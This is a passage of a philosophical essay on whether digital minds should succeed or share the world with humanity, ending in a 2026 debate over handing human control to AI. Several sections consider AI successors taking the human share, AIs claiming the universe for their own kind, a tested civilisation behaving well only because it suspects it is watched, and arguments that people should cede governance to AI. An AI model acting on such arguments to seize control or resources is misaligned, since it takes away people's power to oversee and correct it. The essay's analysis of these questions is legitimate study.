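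| Who gets the resources | Value on the total view, compared with the best option | Value by ordinary human standards, compared with the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | very low | 100% |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100% | very low |
| Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01% | about 99.99% | perhaps 90% or more |

The last option does extremely well by both standards because digital minds would make the future so rich. If they used all the Sun's energy, a 0.01% share would be roughly 220,000 times the sunlight that now reaches Earth. But if humans and digital minds all had to live on Earth, 0.01% of the land would be about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Connecticut, which could not support eight billion people. Limited resources therefore count against humans mainly while their successors are confined to this planet.

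Strictly, the total view still favours giving humans nothing. If all the resources could support 10²⁰ digital lives, there would be 10¹⁶ fewer after setting aside the human share. Shulman and Bostrom offer several reasons for sharing anyway, including the chance that the total view is mistaken and the advantages of a compromise acceptable to both sides. The first reason is stronger here. A person who is even slightly unsure whether machines are conscious can keep some humans as protection against a terrible mistake, and on the total view this gives up a ten-thousandth of the value.

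Other reasons for creating successors do not require them to replace humanity. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. People could gain this benefit and still have human descendants.

### How sharing could fail

Agreeing on how humans and digital minds should share wealth is easier than keeping to the agreement. Suppose a rich world pays each of its ten billion people $20,000 a year and decides that digital minds have an equal claim. There are ten million of them at first, and their number doubles every month. If the fund doesn't grow, everyone's annual payment falls to about $9,900 after ten months and about $150 after seventeen. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a human who depended on it would starve. The digital minds would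 also have nearly all the votes, so they could change the rules on property.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest restricting digital minds in ways that humans might accept for themselves in similar circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could copy themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds would not necessarily discriminate against them.

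*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the paper it discusses seems to conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One mind might get far more from a resource than a human would, or a huge number of ordinary minds might together have a stronger claim. Limits on copying would help with the second but do little about a single mind with an enormous capacity for happiness. Nicholas Agar concluded that humans have reason not to create beings with such strong claims.

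People might also try to keep up by merging with machines, though Alexander doubts that this would work for long. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a grandmaster and a chess program together could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

Adding successors alongside humans would stop being an option if they grew strong enough to take the human share and nobody could stop them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the arrangement, though they ask whether it is acceptable to design a mind's preferences so that it will consent. Addition would also be impossible if a catastrophe was going to kill all humans whatever we did. Lavazza and Vilaça consider this case, and it is the easiest one in which to welcome successors, provided they are conscious, because they would take nothing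 from humans.

Choosing replacement also gives up the option of addition. Humans who share the world with successors can still decide later to have no more children, but nobody can reverse replacement after the last human has died, except perhaps by recreating humans from stored records. So even someone who finds Shiller persuasive has a reason to begin with addition and wait until people understand consciousness better.

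### Which successors would be worth having

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), Paul Christiano tries to define which successors we should be happy with. An unaligned AI, in his sense, is not trying to do what humans want, but it might still do something wonderful with the universe. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of surviving to build an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least nine-tenths as much as a future with aligned AI. This standard is demanding, though Christiano is mainly considering what successors would do with the rest of the universe, not what would happen to people on Earth.

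He rejects the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. People who believe this are thinking of AIs as children, but he thinks comparing them to companies is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit, and it is not obvious that this would be worth anything.

Christiano's example of a good successor is deliberately far-fetched. People run a simulation of Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, and just before it reaches our stage of development, they show it the real world and hand over control. He finds the golden rule compelling and thinks it may extend to such strangers, since we would have wanted the same in their place. To avoid choosing a cruel civilisation, people could first test whether its members would hand control to another simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. The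 test might select for generosity that would also protect humans on Earth. But running the simulation would mean repeating an enormous amount of evolution's suffering, and a clever civilisation might guess that it was being tested and behave accordingly.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander looks for features that would make successors worth having. He imagines robots who settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments to great robots of the past and make art that we could not understand. He contrasts them with a machine that turns everything into paperclips and makes no art. He hopes that successors would be conscious and would care about art, science and philosophy. Any capable machine would study physics because it is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains work.

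Alexander would also be more comfortable with successors who were clearly separate individuals. This preference is harder to justify. If a single vast mind were happy and curious, it is unclear what would be lost without other minds, except perhaps friendship and the chance of disagreement.

He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. He does not expect such AIs to appear by default, and thinks that making successors we could be proud of would take the same work as making AIs we could trust to decide humanity's fate. His appeal to rights explains why we may resist an invasion, but not why we would object to kind, conscious, music-loving machines that looked after a human population as it peacefully died out.

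## The case for keeping present humanity

Suppose the kind, conscious, music-loving machines keep their promises, and the last humans die old, childless and content. Nobody has violated anyone's rights. Someone who still thinks this is a bad outcome needs a reason other than rights or doubts about machine minds. One reason is that humans are our own kind. Another is that humanity is valuable and already exists. Much of what people do now may also lose its point if nobody suitable comes after them, and humans may be entitled to judge the future by human standards. These reasons favor preserving different things, and not all of them count against the Martians.

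### Which side to take

Bernard Williams defended taking the human side in "The Human Prejudice", a late lecture published after he died in 2003. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are wiser than we are and could run Earth better. They might offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and any cultural habits that got in the way, or they might conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research, *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011).

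Perhaps such aliens are impossible. Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, argues that a moral alien civilisation would adopt a rule against interfering with us, since even human science-fiction writers have thought of one. Alexander says in *Should The Future Be Human?* that aliens who wanted to kill humanity would not be as superior as they thought. But aliens who only wanted to improve us might be sincere, and even right about our faults, so Williams's question remains.

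Williams's defence rests on the idea, which Finneron-Burns borrowed from him, that something can matter to us without mattering to the universe. Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams thought ethics comes from human beings, so it is enough that "human beings matter more to us".

Critics call this speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Williams replied that a racist who has to defend himself usually claims, falsely, that the other group is less intelligent or less honest, whereas someone who runs into a burning building because there is a human being inside offers no further reason and feels no need of one. He admitted that this difference doesn't prove that favoring humans is justified. But critics who want to replace "human" with "rational" or "able to suffer" have to explain why those properties count, and if they count because they matter to us, being human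 counts for the same reason.

In his teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger doubts that the two are on the same footing. A person can start from the judgement that suffering is bad without supposing that suffering has cosmic significance. Hettinger also asks which group loyalties are acceptable. Williams needed an answer because he compared loyalty to the species with ethnic loyalty, which he knew has often come with lies and violence.

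The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002) reports that he drew another distinction between the human prejudice and racism in the lecture. Oppressed human groups eventually speak up for themselves, he argued, but animals never will, so the only question about animals is how humans should treat them. Even if this argument holds for animals, it fails for artificial minds. Machines can already hold a conversation, and a conscious one could demand a reason for being ranked below humans.

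Williams also attacked the impartial observer that utilitarians often appeal to, who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He thought that anyone who felt all that suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that the observer should feel the happiness too, and Grau answered that happiness could not console a being in such torment. But the argument shows only that no sane person could be the observer. Someone could still add up the suffering correctly without feeling it, as a bankruptcy accountant adds up losses without feeling what each creditor feels.

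Singer replied to the alien case that he would be on the side that does what is right, even if, in some barely imaginable situation, that meant the end of our species. Savulescu thought that people might resist out of self-interest, but that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau fairly objects that self-interest doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether an impartial moralist could justify resistance on moral grounds. Neither Singer nor Savulescu has shown how one could.

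Who is on the human side is less clear. Savulescu imagined discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. Few of us would mind much, so he concluded that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still count those neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being never depended on chemistry or genes. He notes that Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also takes Williams's concept of a human being to be more than biological. Grau's reply answers Savulescu, but it weakens Williams's argument against successors. If silicon neighbours are human because they have always shared our lives, machines that had sat on the harbour town's council for three hundred years might also qualify, while the Martians, whom nobody on Earth had met for half a million years, might not.

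### From family to species

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery makes a plainer appeal to partiality in *Why I am not a successionist*. She grants that a definition of value that required biological bodies would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder people could take their place. If extinction were nearly certain anyway, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she doesn't want anyone to choose to replace humanity.

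Sterilising people, as in the family comparison, violates their rights in a way that peaceful replacement does not. A closer parallel would be a childless woman who leaves her house to a deserving stranger. Few people would think she had betrayed her family. Panickssery also calls her preference hardwired. A commenter on the post objected that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and that he worked hard to keep it in check. Another reader answered that we can distinguish drives that sabotage our other aims from preferences that don't. Whether a preference for humans interferes with our other aims then depends on whether there is room for everyone.

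People may usually favour their own, within limits. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education while other children go without, but he may not steal from them to pay for it. If partiality towards humanity works the same way, it is quite a strong reason against creating replacements, because beings who never exist have no complaint. Once conscious machines do exist, humans would still be allowed to favour one another, but not to switch the machines off just to use their electricity.

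Machines could also be partial to their own kind. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* asks why AIs should not claim the whole reachable universe for their own kind, if every group may pursue its own desires whatever morality says. Panickssery's position allows for this. She says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs, and it would be just as odd to tell machines to prefer humans. Her argument can persuade only humans, so it is useful only while humans still make the decision.

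She accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, so she could accept the Martians. She is even open to running the process quickly in a computer, provided everyone along the way really lived, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce. She thinks she might also agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, if she could reflect on every step. But then she wants to protect a way of changing, and if parents endorsed every step from flesh to circuits, it is hard to see how she could object to the result.

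### What is already here

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. On this view, a librarian could often reasonably refuse to sell a medieval prayer book even if the money would buy two finer ones. Cohen described two ways of valuing a thing apart from how much value it contains. We may value it as the particular thing it is, as the librarian values the book, or because of its special relation to us, as Cohen valued an old eraser he had used for most of his career. He added, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their wishes.

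Humanity may have both personal and particular value. The personal kind leads back to partiality, but a nonhuman could recognize the particular kind, just as you can see why someone should keep a prayer book you don't own. Cohen's argument could therefore in principle persuade the machines, unlike Panickssery's. A successor that shared Cohen's attitude would have reason to keep humans even if they had nothing to offer it.

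The strength of this reason is unclear, partly because Cohen asked readers not to expect him to weigh his conservative truth against other truths that might conflict with it. Harry Brighouse (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disagreed with that remark. In a passage quoted in *Question of conservatism* (2008), Cohen said that, "within limits", we should not replace valuable things with more valuable ones, and he admitted that conservatives give up some value to keep valuable things.

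If machines could get 120 times as much good life from the same energy, a conservative who only counted existing value double would still have to let them replace us. But a thing's particular value doesn't depend on how many resources it uses. A small humanity with its own towns and quarrels would still be humanity, so a conservative could accept the tiny share of resources for humans that Shulman and Bostrom describe. On a crowded Earth, keeping humanity would mean giving up more, and Cohen's argument doesn't establish how much would be too much.

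In *Question of conservatism*, Richard Chappell doubts that the bias is a principle. He thinks our unwillingness to swap our friends for better ones shows only that love distorts our preferences, in ways that are fortunate but not strictly rational. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, offers a way to resist this with what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which resembles the person-affecting view but applies to valuable objects instead of persons. On this view, destroying a cathedral is bad for that cathedral, but failing to build a better one isn't bad for any cathedral. The idea that something can be bad for an object may be easier to accept for humanity than for a building, because humanity consists of people, but in a peaceful replacement things don't go badly for any of those people.

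The slow-change case is hard for a conservative because a valuable thing can last while it changes. An old town may survive having every house rebuilt, one by one, and still lose what visitors came to see. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, conclude that Cohen's view gives no sweeping objection to enhancing people and may even support enhancements that preserve valuable human features, though it may limit how people go about it. On that reading, a conservative would accept the Martians growing long limbs but object if they bred out laughter.

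### Someone to come after

Cohen's argument is about what humanity is worth. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler looked instead at how much the living depend on those who will follow them. By "afterlife" he meant only that other people live on after one's death. He asked readers to imagine knowing that they would die at a normal age, but that an asteroid would destroy Earth thirty days later. He expected most people to be appalled and to lose interest in much of what they had been doing.

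Some of that horror would be about children and friends dying young. To set that aside, Scheffler turned to a situation from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which everyone is infertile and no baby has been born for twenty-five years. Everyone now alive will live out a full life, and then there will be nobody. Scheffler thought that people would still lose heart. He concluded that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival does. We carry on working even though we know that we will die, but we might not if we knew that nobody else would be born.

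This is a prediction about people's feelings, and nobody has tested it. In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Susan Wolf suggested that people might recover from the shock and find reason enough to live in looking after one another. A nurse who eases someone's pain does something worthwhile whether or not anyone will be alive a century later. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy gives up his homework because the universe is expanding, and his mother objects that Brooklyn is not. Similarly, people already know that Earth will not be habitable forever, and almost all of them carry on with their lives, which may also count against the prediction.

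If distance matters so much, our dependence on later generations is a reason to protect mainly the next few. Nobody's work today becomes pointless because humans will disappear in a million years. But every later generation would depend in the same way on the generations after it, so whenever humanity ended, the last people would be in the same situation as the characters in James's novel.

They would not be alone, however, if machines were taking over. Whether machines could be the successors people need depends on what those people are doing.

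| What someone is doing now | Would the Martians do as followers? | Would conscious machines do? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a cure for pancreatic cancer | yes, if they still get it | no, because nobody would have a pancreas |
| Trying to prove a theorem | yes | yes |
| Writing songs | probably | only if music moves them |
| Keeping up a village festival | if they care to | if they care to |
| Hoping for great-grandchildren | yes | not for most people |

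This dependence is therefore a reason to preserve certain activities, and to preserve the human species only as far as those activities need it. A mathematician might be delighted to have machines as heirs. Machines would have no use for a cancer researcher's cure, though she might be consoled that the disease had gone. The reason is strongest for people whose work serves human bodies or belongs to a tradition they want others to continue. Those who want a tradition continued could teach it to machines, provided the machines came to care about it.

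Scheffler took our reactions as evidence that we already care about humanity's future for its own sake. He didn't propose bringing people into the world mainly to keep cancer researchers motivated, which would be odd. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick tried to explain what we would be caring about. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, as many people think a language or a species of tiger is. He cannot object to extinction on the ground that it prevents many happy lives, because he denies that the happiness of a possible person is in itself a reason to create them.

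On this account, there is reason to have enough people to preserve humanity, but not to have as many as possible. Ten billion humans preserve humanity no better than one billion, except that a larger population is less likely to die out. Frick's argument therefore fits well with sharing. Shiller's "token number" of humans might satisfy it, if they had enough history and culture to be more than preserved specimens. The argument gives a reason against even the gentlest replacement, but it can't be a very strong one, because keeping humanity going requires particular women to be pregnant. If almost everyone freely decided against having children, Frick would have reason to regret it and perhaps to try to persuade them otherwise, but hardly to force them.

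### By human standards

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar defended what he called species-relativism, the view that experiences which members of one species rightly value may be worth little to members of another. A posthuman might rank its own pleasures far above anything in our lives. Humans can accept that this ranking is right for a posthuman and still have no reason to adopt it. People still follow matches between chess grandmasters, for example, although programs have been able to beat any human for about twenty years, and Agar thinks such preferences are sound.

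Agar directed the argument at people who want radical enhancement, which would take their abilities far beyond what any human has had. He accepts moderate enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he compared radical change to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people already replaced by aliens promise the others that they will be content. The promise is probably true, but future contentment gives you little reason to agree to a change that would produce it by altering what you care about.

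This argument protects a way of living for the people who already live it. It gives someone a good reason to turn down an operation, but a much weaker reason to prevent machines from existing, since on Agar's view the machines' lives might be excellent by the standards that properly apply to them. It is also a weak argument against slow change. Each generation of settlers would judge its children by its own standards and find them only slightly odd, and by the time anyone wanted something that a twenty-first-century human would find worthless, the standards would have changed too.

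In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the bolder claim that humanness is a moral quality in its own right, independent of happiness. His evidence is that *Brave New World* horrifies readers even though its drugged citizens are happy. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future passes if its inhabitants can still appreciate Shakespeare and his lovers, rivals and ungrateful children still resemble people they know.

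Hoel thinks three kinds of future would fail. In one, parents design their children. He borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, in which a gene for helping others can spread if *rb* + *Be* > *c*. Here *r* is how closely the helper is related to those it helps, *b* is what they gain, *Be* is the extra benefit to the group, and *c* is the cost to the helper. If *rb* is 1, *Be* is 4 and *c* is 3, the gene can spread, because 5 is more than 3. But parents who choose genes for their own child's advantage will ignore the benefit to the group, compare 1 with 3, and leave the gene out. Biologists dispute how much selection between groups has mattered, and many parents want kind children as well as successful ones. Still, this is a real danger for the slow-change case, because every family's choice could be small and sensible while the population became less generous.

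In another of Hoel's futures, people link their brains until billions of minds merge into one, which he compares to murder. In the third, unconscious machines take over. Hoel relies on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Fewer than 18% of the philosophers in a 2020 survey thought that the room understood Chinese. That supports Hoel's claim that a system could behave intelligently without understanding anything, but it doesn't show that every machine would lack understanding. A conscious machine brought up on human books might pass the Shakespeare Test more easily than a Martian who knew nothing about human culture, so the test protects a culture and some shared traits, and the species only incidentally.

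Hoel also argues that we cannot make moral judgements about inhuman societies, because our ethics doesn't apply to, say, the murder of a mind with endless copies. But if we can't judge such societies, we can't condemn them either. His case is stronger when he states a personal preference for fallible humans, even with their holocausts. One reader replied that humans are wrecking the planet because they are human, and that editing out our short-sightedness might be the best way to save us. People edited in this way could presumably still enjoy *Hamlet*.

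### What our ancestors could have argued

One objection to the case for keeping present humanity is that its arguments favour whoever makes them. Half a million years ago our ancestors had heavy brows and no chins. Suppose they could have foreseen us, with our flat faces, our cities full of strangers and our indifference to most of what they loved. If the case is sound, they could apparently have made it for themselves, and they should have prevented us, yet most of us are glad they didn't.

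This objection threatens Scheffler's view the least. On his view, the ancestors needed someone to live after them, and their children did, and kept the fires going. Cohen and Frick could say that the ancestors' reason to preserve their own kind was not a reason to prevent ours from existing, since both could have lived at the same time, as modern humans and Neanderthals did for a while. We might even agree with them. If a few thousand *Homo erectus* were still living on Java, hardly anyone would think it an improvement to replace them with more of us.

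Panickssery answers that our ancestors were never replaced. She contrasts chimps who evolve into humans with chimps who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas grow clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. Chimps are our cousins, not our ancestors, but the comparison works just as well with our actual ape ancestors. No parent in the line from ape to human had cause to object, because every child was recognisably their own. This answer protects partiality from the objection, but its defenders must then give up any complaint about slow change, including change that ends in creatures we would detest.

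Williams and Agar can give a better reply by accepting that our ancestors may have had reason to prevent us from existing. We are glad they failed, but that doesn't show they would have been wrong to prevent us, because what people are glad about depends on their own position. A man may be glad that his grandmother married a violent drunk, since he would not exist otherwise, and still think she had every reason to refuse. The Neanderthals, who disappeared after modern humans moved into their territory, are a closer case. If they had understood what was happening and driven the newcomers out, it would be strange to accuse them of prejudice.

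Hoel can't say this so easily, because he calls humanness innately moral, rather than good only to humans, and says we are the best it is going to get. A Stone Age ancestor could have said the same of his own kind, and Hoel would have to explain why the ancestor was mistaken and he is not.

The reply that Williams and Agar can give also has a drawback, which is that only humans need accept the case it makes for keeping humanity. Successors could agree that the people who tried to prevent their existence had good reasons, and still be just as glad that those people failed.

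## Who may hand over control

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison about whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct, a term from Roman law, is the right to live on an estate and eat its fruit without selling or ruining it. Jefferson imagined Louis XV and his contemporaries borrowing from the bankers of Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", on terms that required later generations of Frenchmen to pay interest forever. He thought those generations would owe the bankers nothing.

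Jefferson calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. According to the mortality tables he used, half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after that time, and that anyone who enforces it for longer is acting by force and not by right. At modern death rates, the same calculation gives between thirty and forty years. In a town of long-lived people who each have a one-in-two-thousand chance of dying in any year, it gives nearly 1,400 years, so a founding majority there could rule over newcomers for that long without breaking Jefferson's rule.

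Madison replied in February 1790. He thought that a government with a fixed expiry date would never earn the respect that comes with age, and that nobody would want to buy land if the laws protecting it were about to lapse. He also pointed out that some debts benefit those who repay them. Americans had borrowed to win their independence, and their grandchildren would enjoy it. He thought that people who benefit from the improvements of the dead take on some of their obligations. Jefferson's rule also seemed to free anyone who had just come of age from existing laws, since they had never agreed to them. Madison thought we may instead infer people's tacit assent when they do not object.

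Their letters raise two questions about succession: whether the living may bind later people, as a constitution does, and whether they may give away what later people would have held. In 1867 Russia sold Alaska to the United States for $7.2 million, and no later Russian could undo the sale. Neither government asked the Tlingit, who had lived there for thousands of years and did not think Alaska was Russia's to sell.

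A permanent handover to machines would force later humans to live under an authority they had not chosen and take away their chance to choose another. Whether the machines would govern well is a separate question. Someone could accept every premise of Shiller's argument for artificial successors and still deny that a company, a parliament or a whole generation has the right to act on it.

Jefferson's principle protects later people only if they exist. If everyone alive freely agreed to have no children and leave the world to machines, there would be no later humans to object. A right of self-determination therefore provides no grounds for objecting to a peaceful replacement that everyone accepts. In practice, some people would refuse, and they could object on the basis of that right.

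### The handover dispute

In the autumn of 2026, people who build or write about artificial intelligence began arguing over "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the science writer Ruxandra Teslo uses the word for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. An employee of a large AI company told her that he did not prefer this outcome, but saw no other once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) existed, and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo doubts that people would have much to do for one another in such a world. She also asks what democracy would mean there, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

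Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had described the same attitude in a lecture at Harvard in October, calling it the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In the written version, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball says that he despises the consensus. OpenAI's website has a copy, *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own.

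Ball's main example is a company whose managers give up control because human involvement only slows it down. This is the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues feared, and it creates a problem for consent. If each step is a sensible business decision, no one ever puts the whole transfer to a vote.

In *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others the view that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably protect people better than any person can. She mentioned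 an old product slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thought the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its story.

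Both accounts could be largely true, since Amodei was speaking for himself and the sources were describing employees. The public remarks Mills quotes from him are mostly about particular fields, such as safety-critical decisions and scientific research, although in one he raises the possibility of AI systems deciding how to distribute resources. Rival companies had a commercial interest in the story. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of taking positions for effect while building much the same products. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agrees with Amodei, having called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month.

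Amodei distinguishes governing people from automating tasks. An AI can drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program without running the world, and he thinks such automation will often be worth having. He would still limit some of it, particularly the use of AI to build more advanced AI without meaningful human supervision.

### The argument from better decisions

The case for a handover starts from tasks of this kind and moves on to government.

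1. In some fields AI will make better decisions than people, judged by results that people already care about.
2. Leaving those decisions to people will then cost lives.
3. It is unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to let people die just to keep a decision in human hands.
4. Governing is a field like the others.
5. So once AI can govern better than people, people should let it.

The first three steps look strong in the case of cars. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads every year. If self-driving cars could prevent four-fifths of those deaths, insisting on human drivers would allow about 950,000 avoidable deaths a year, and the pleasure of driving is a weak reason to accept them.

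In *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander defends the fourth step. He condemns "true successionism", in which AIs kill humans or override their interests, and distinguishes it from handoverism, which he understands as meant to serve human interests. He regards the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that the idea sounds strange mainly to people with a nationalist outlook, who want one of their own group in charge.

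But car passengers agree that arriving alive is the better result, whereas citizens disagree about what their government should aim for. Suppose a town can afford either a school or a home for the elderly. An AI could predict exactly what each would do for the residents, but that wouldn't settle how much a child's education should count against an old man's comfort. It could ask everyone and combine their answers, but somebody would have to choose how to combine them, and different methods can lead to different choices. The first premise is therefore much less secure for government than for driving.

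Being right also does not by itself put anyone in charge. The American philosopher David Estlund imagines someone asking an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that a patient needs an operation still has to ask him. Defenders of a handover could answer with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which argues that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps you act on your own reasons better than you would by judging for yourself. A sufficiently wise AI might pass that test. But Raz made an exception for matters in which it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well. Most people would include marriage among these matters, but not drug doses. The argument for a handover works only if nearly all political decisions are like decisions about drug doses. Some are, such as setting safety standards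 for bridges, but it is harder to see whether to go to war or what to teach children that way.

Officials face a further difficulty because the power they would hand over is not theirs. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents law professor Thomas A. Smith's argument about machines whose advice really is better. A person deciding her own affairs can weigh how much she values taking part in the decision. But a litigant has a claim to a decision from someone who must answer for it, so a judge may adopt a machine's analysis as her own but may not just sign it. Locke argued similarly in 1689 that the people give a legislature power "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so it may not pass that power to anyone else. A company has an even weaker claim to hand over control, since the people never gave it any power to govern.

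John Stuart Mill's objection to benevolent despotism, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), applies better to machines than to any king. Mill expected people to become passive under a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all their affairs. Smith makes the modern version more precise. Each decision to defer to a machine may be sound, but over a whole career the habit may weaken a person's ability to judge. Smith therefore thinks that urging people to think for themselves will not help, and that institutions have to be designed so that people keep using their judgement.

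Alexander has another argument that does not depend on machines being wiser than people. Once machines had replaced the workers and soldiers who can now refuse orders, a president or a handful of executives could seize power permanently. Human control of AI would mean control by particular people, who might be worse rulers than the AI. His weakest proposal, "Kemalist AI", is named after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular state. The danger is real, but it only justifies building machines that refuse to help with a coup. Turkey's generals went further, removing elected governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980 and deciding for themselves when the country needed saving.

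### The machines as heirs

Ball calls himself a human chauvinist, meaning that he is partial to humans, but his main argument for human control is historical. Humans came "up out of the mud", invented law and ethics, and wrote and sang. He says our primacy rests on this past, of which the living are stewards. He does not rely on claims that people will always be cleverer or that machines cannot really understand anything, and he expects such arguments to fail.

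But nobody alive invented law either. People today have the past only by inheritance, so the argument needs a rule about who can inherit. If people inherit the past by learning it, a machine trained on most of what people have written has learned more of it than any person. Biological descent seems to have little to do with songs and laws, and it fits badly with how people treat newcomers. A woman who moves to France at thirty and becomes a citizen can talk about "our Revolution" although her ancestors were in Vietnam at the time.

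Ball grants that the machines are heirs too "in some sense". *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critique of his lecture in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports him saying that AI systems might join the conversation but would have to recognise that it is a "human conversation". That does not explain why AI systems that join should never have an equal say. The critique faults him for valuing human activity because it is human, without saying what makes it valuable.

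Even if machines are heirs, the argument from inheritance supports at most sharing with them, as in the addition case, not letting them take over. When a farmer leaves her land to two children, the cleverer one doesn't get all of it. Madison's point about debts also applies to machines. Heirs who benefit from what the dead built take on obligations, and machines made from the human record would have benefited from it more than anyone.

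Ball's essay contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on history. People's lives can go well or badly, they bear the consequences of their choices, and a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement. This is a good reason to deny that intelligence gives machines a right to rule. But it supports equal standing rather than human primacy, because the neighbour with better judgement is a citizen too. If machines turned out to have lives that could go well or badly, the same argument could apply to them.

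### Whether there is another plan

In December Zvi Mowshowitz objected on his blog, thezvi, that people who oppose a handover have nothing to put in its place. Apart from not building superintelligence at all, he says, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. He accepts that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, but wonders what democratic control of such systems would mean in practice. He thinks most companies know that a handover is unwanted and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of something better.

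Ball's company example shows why the alternatives might be unstable. A firm or country whose human managers take a week to approve what its rival does in an hour will lose ground unless the rival slows down too. Mowshowitz discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. That would require capping the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

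Days earlier, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* had proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, to be relaxed as safety methods and human abilities improve. The company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. This is close to Mowshowitz's exception, since it means not building machines that people could not control. The limits would work only if rival companies and governments also accepted them and could check that others were complying.

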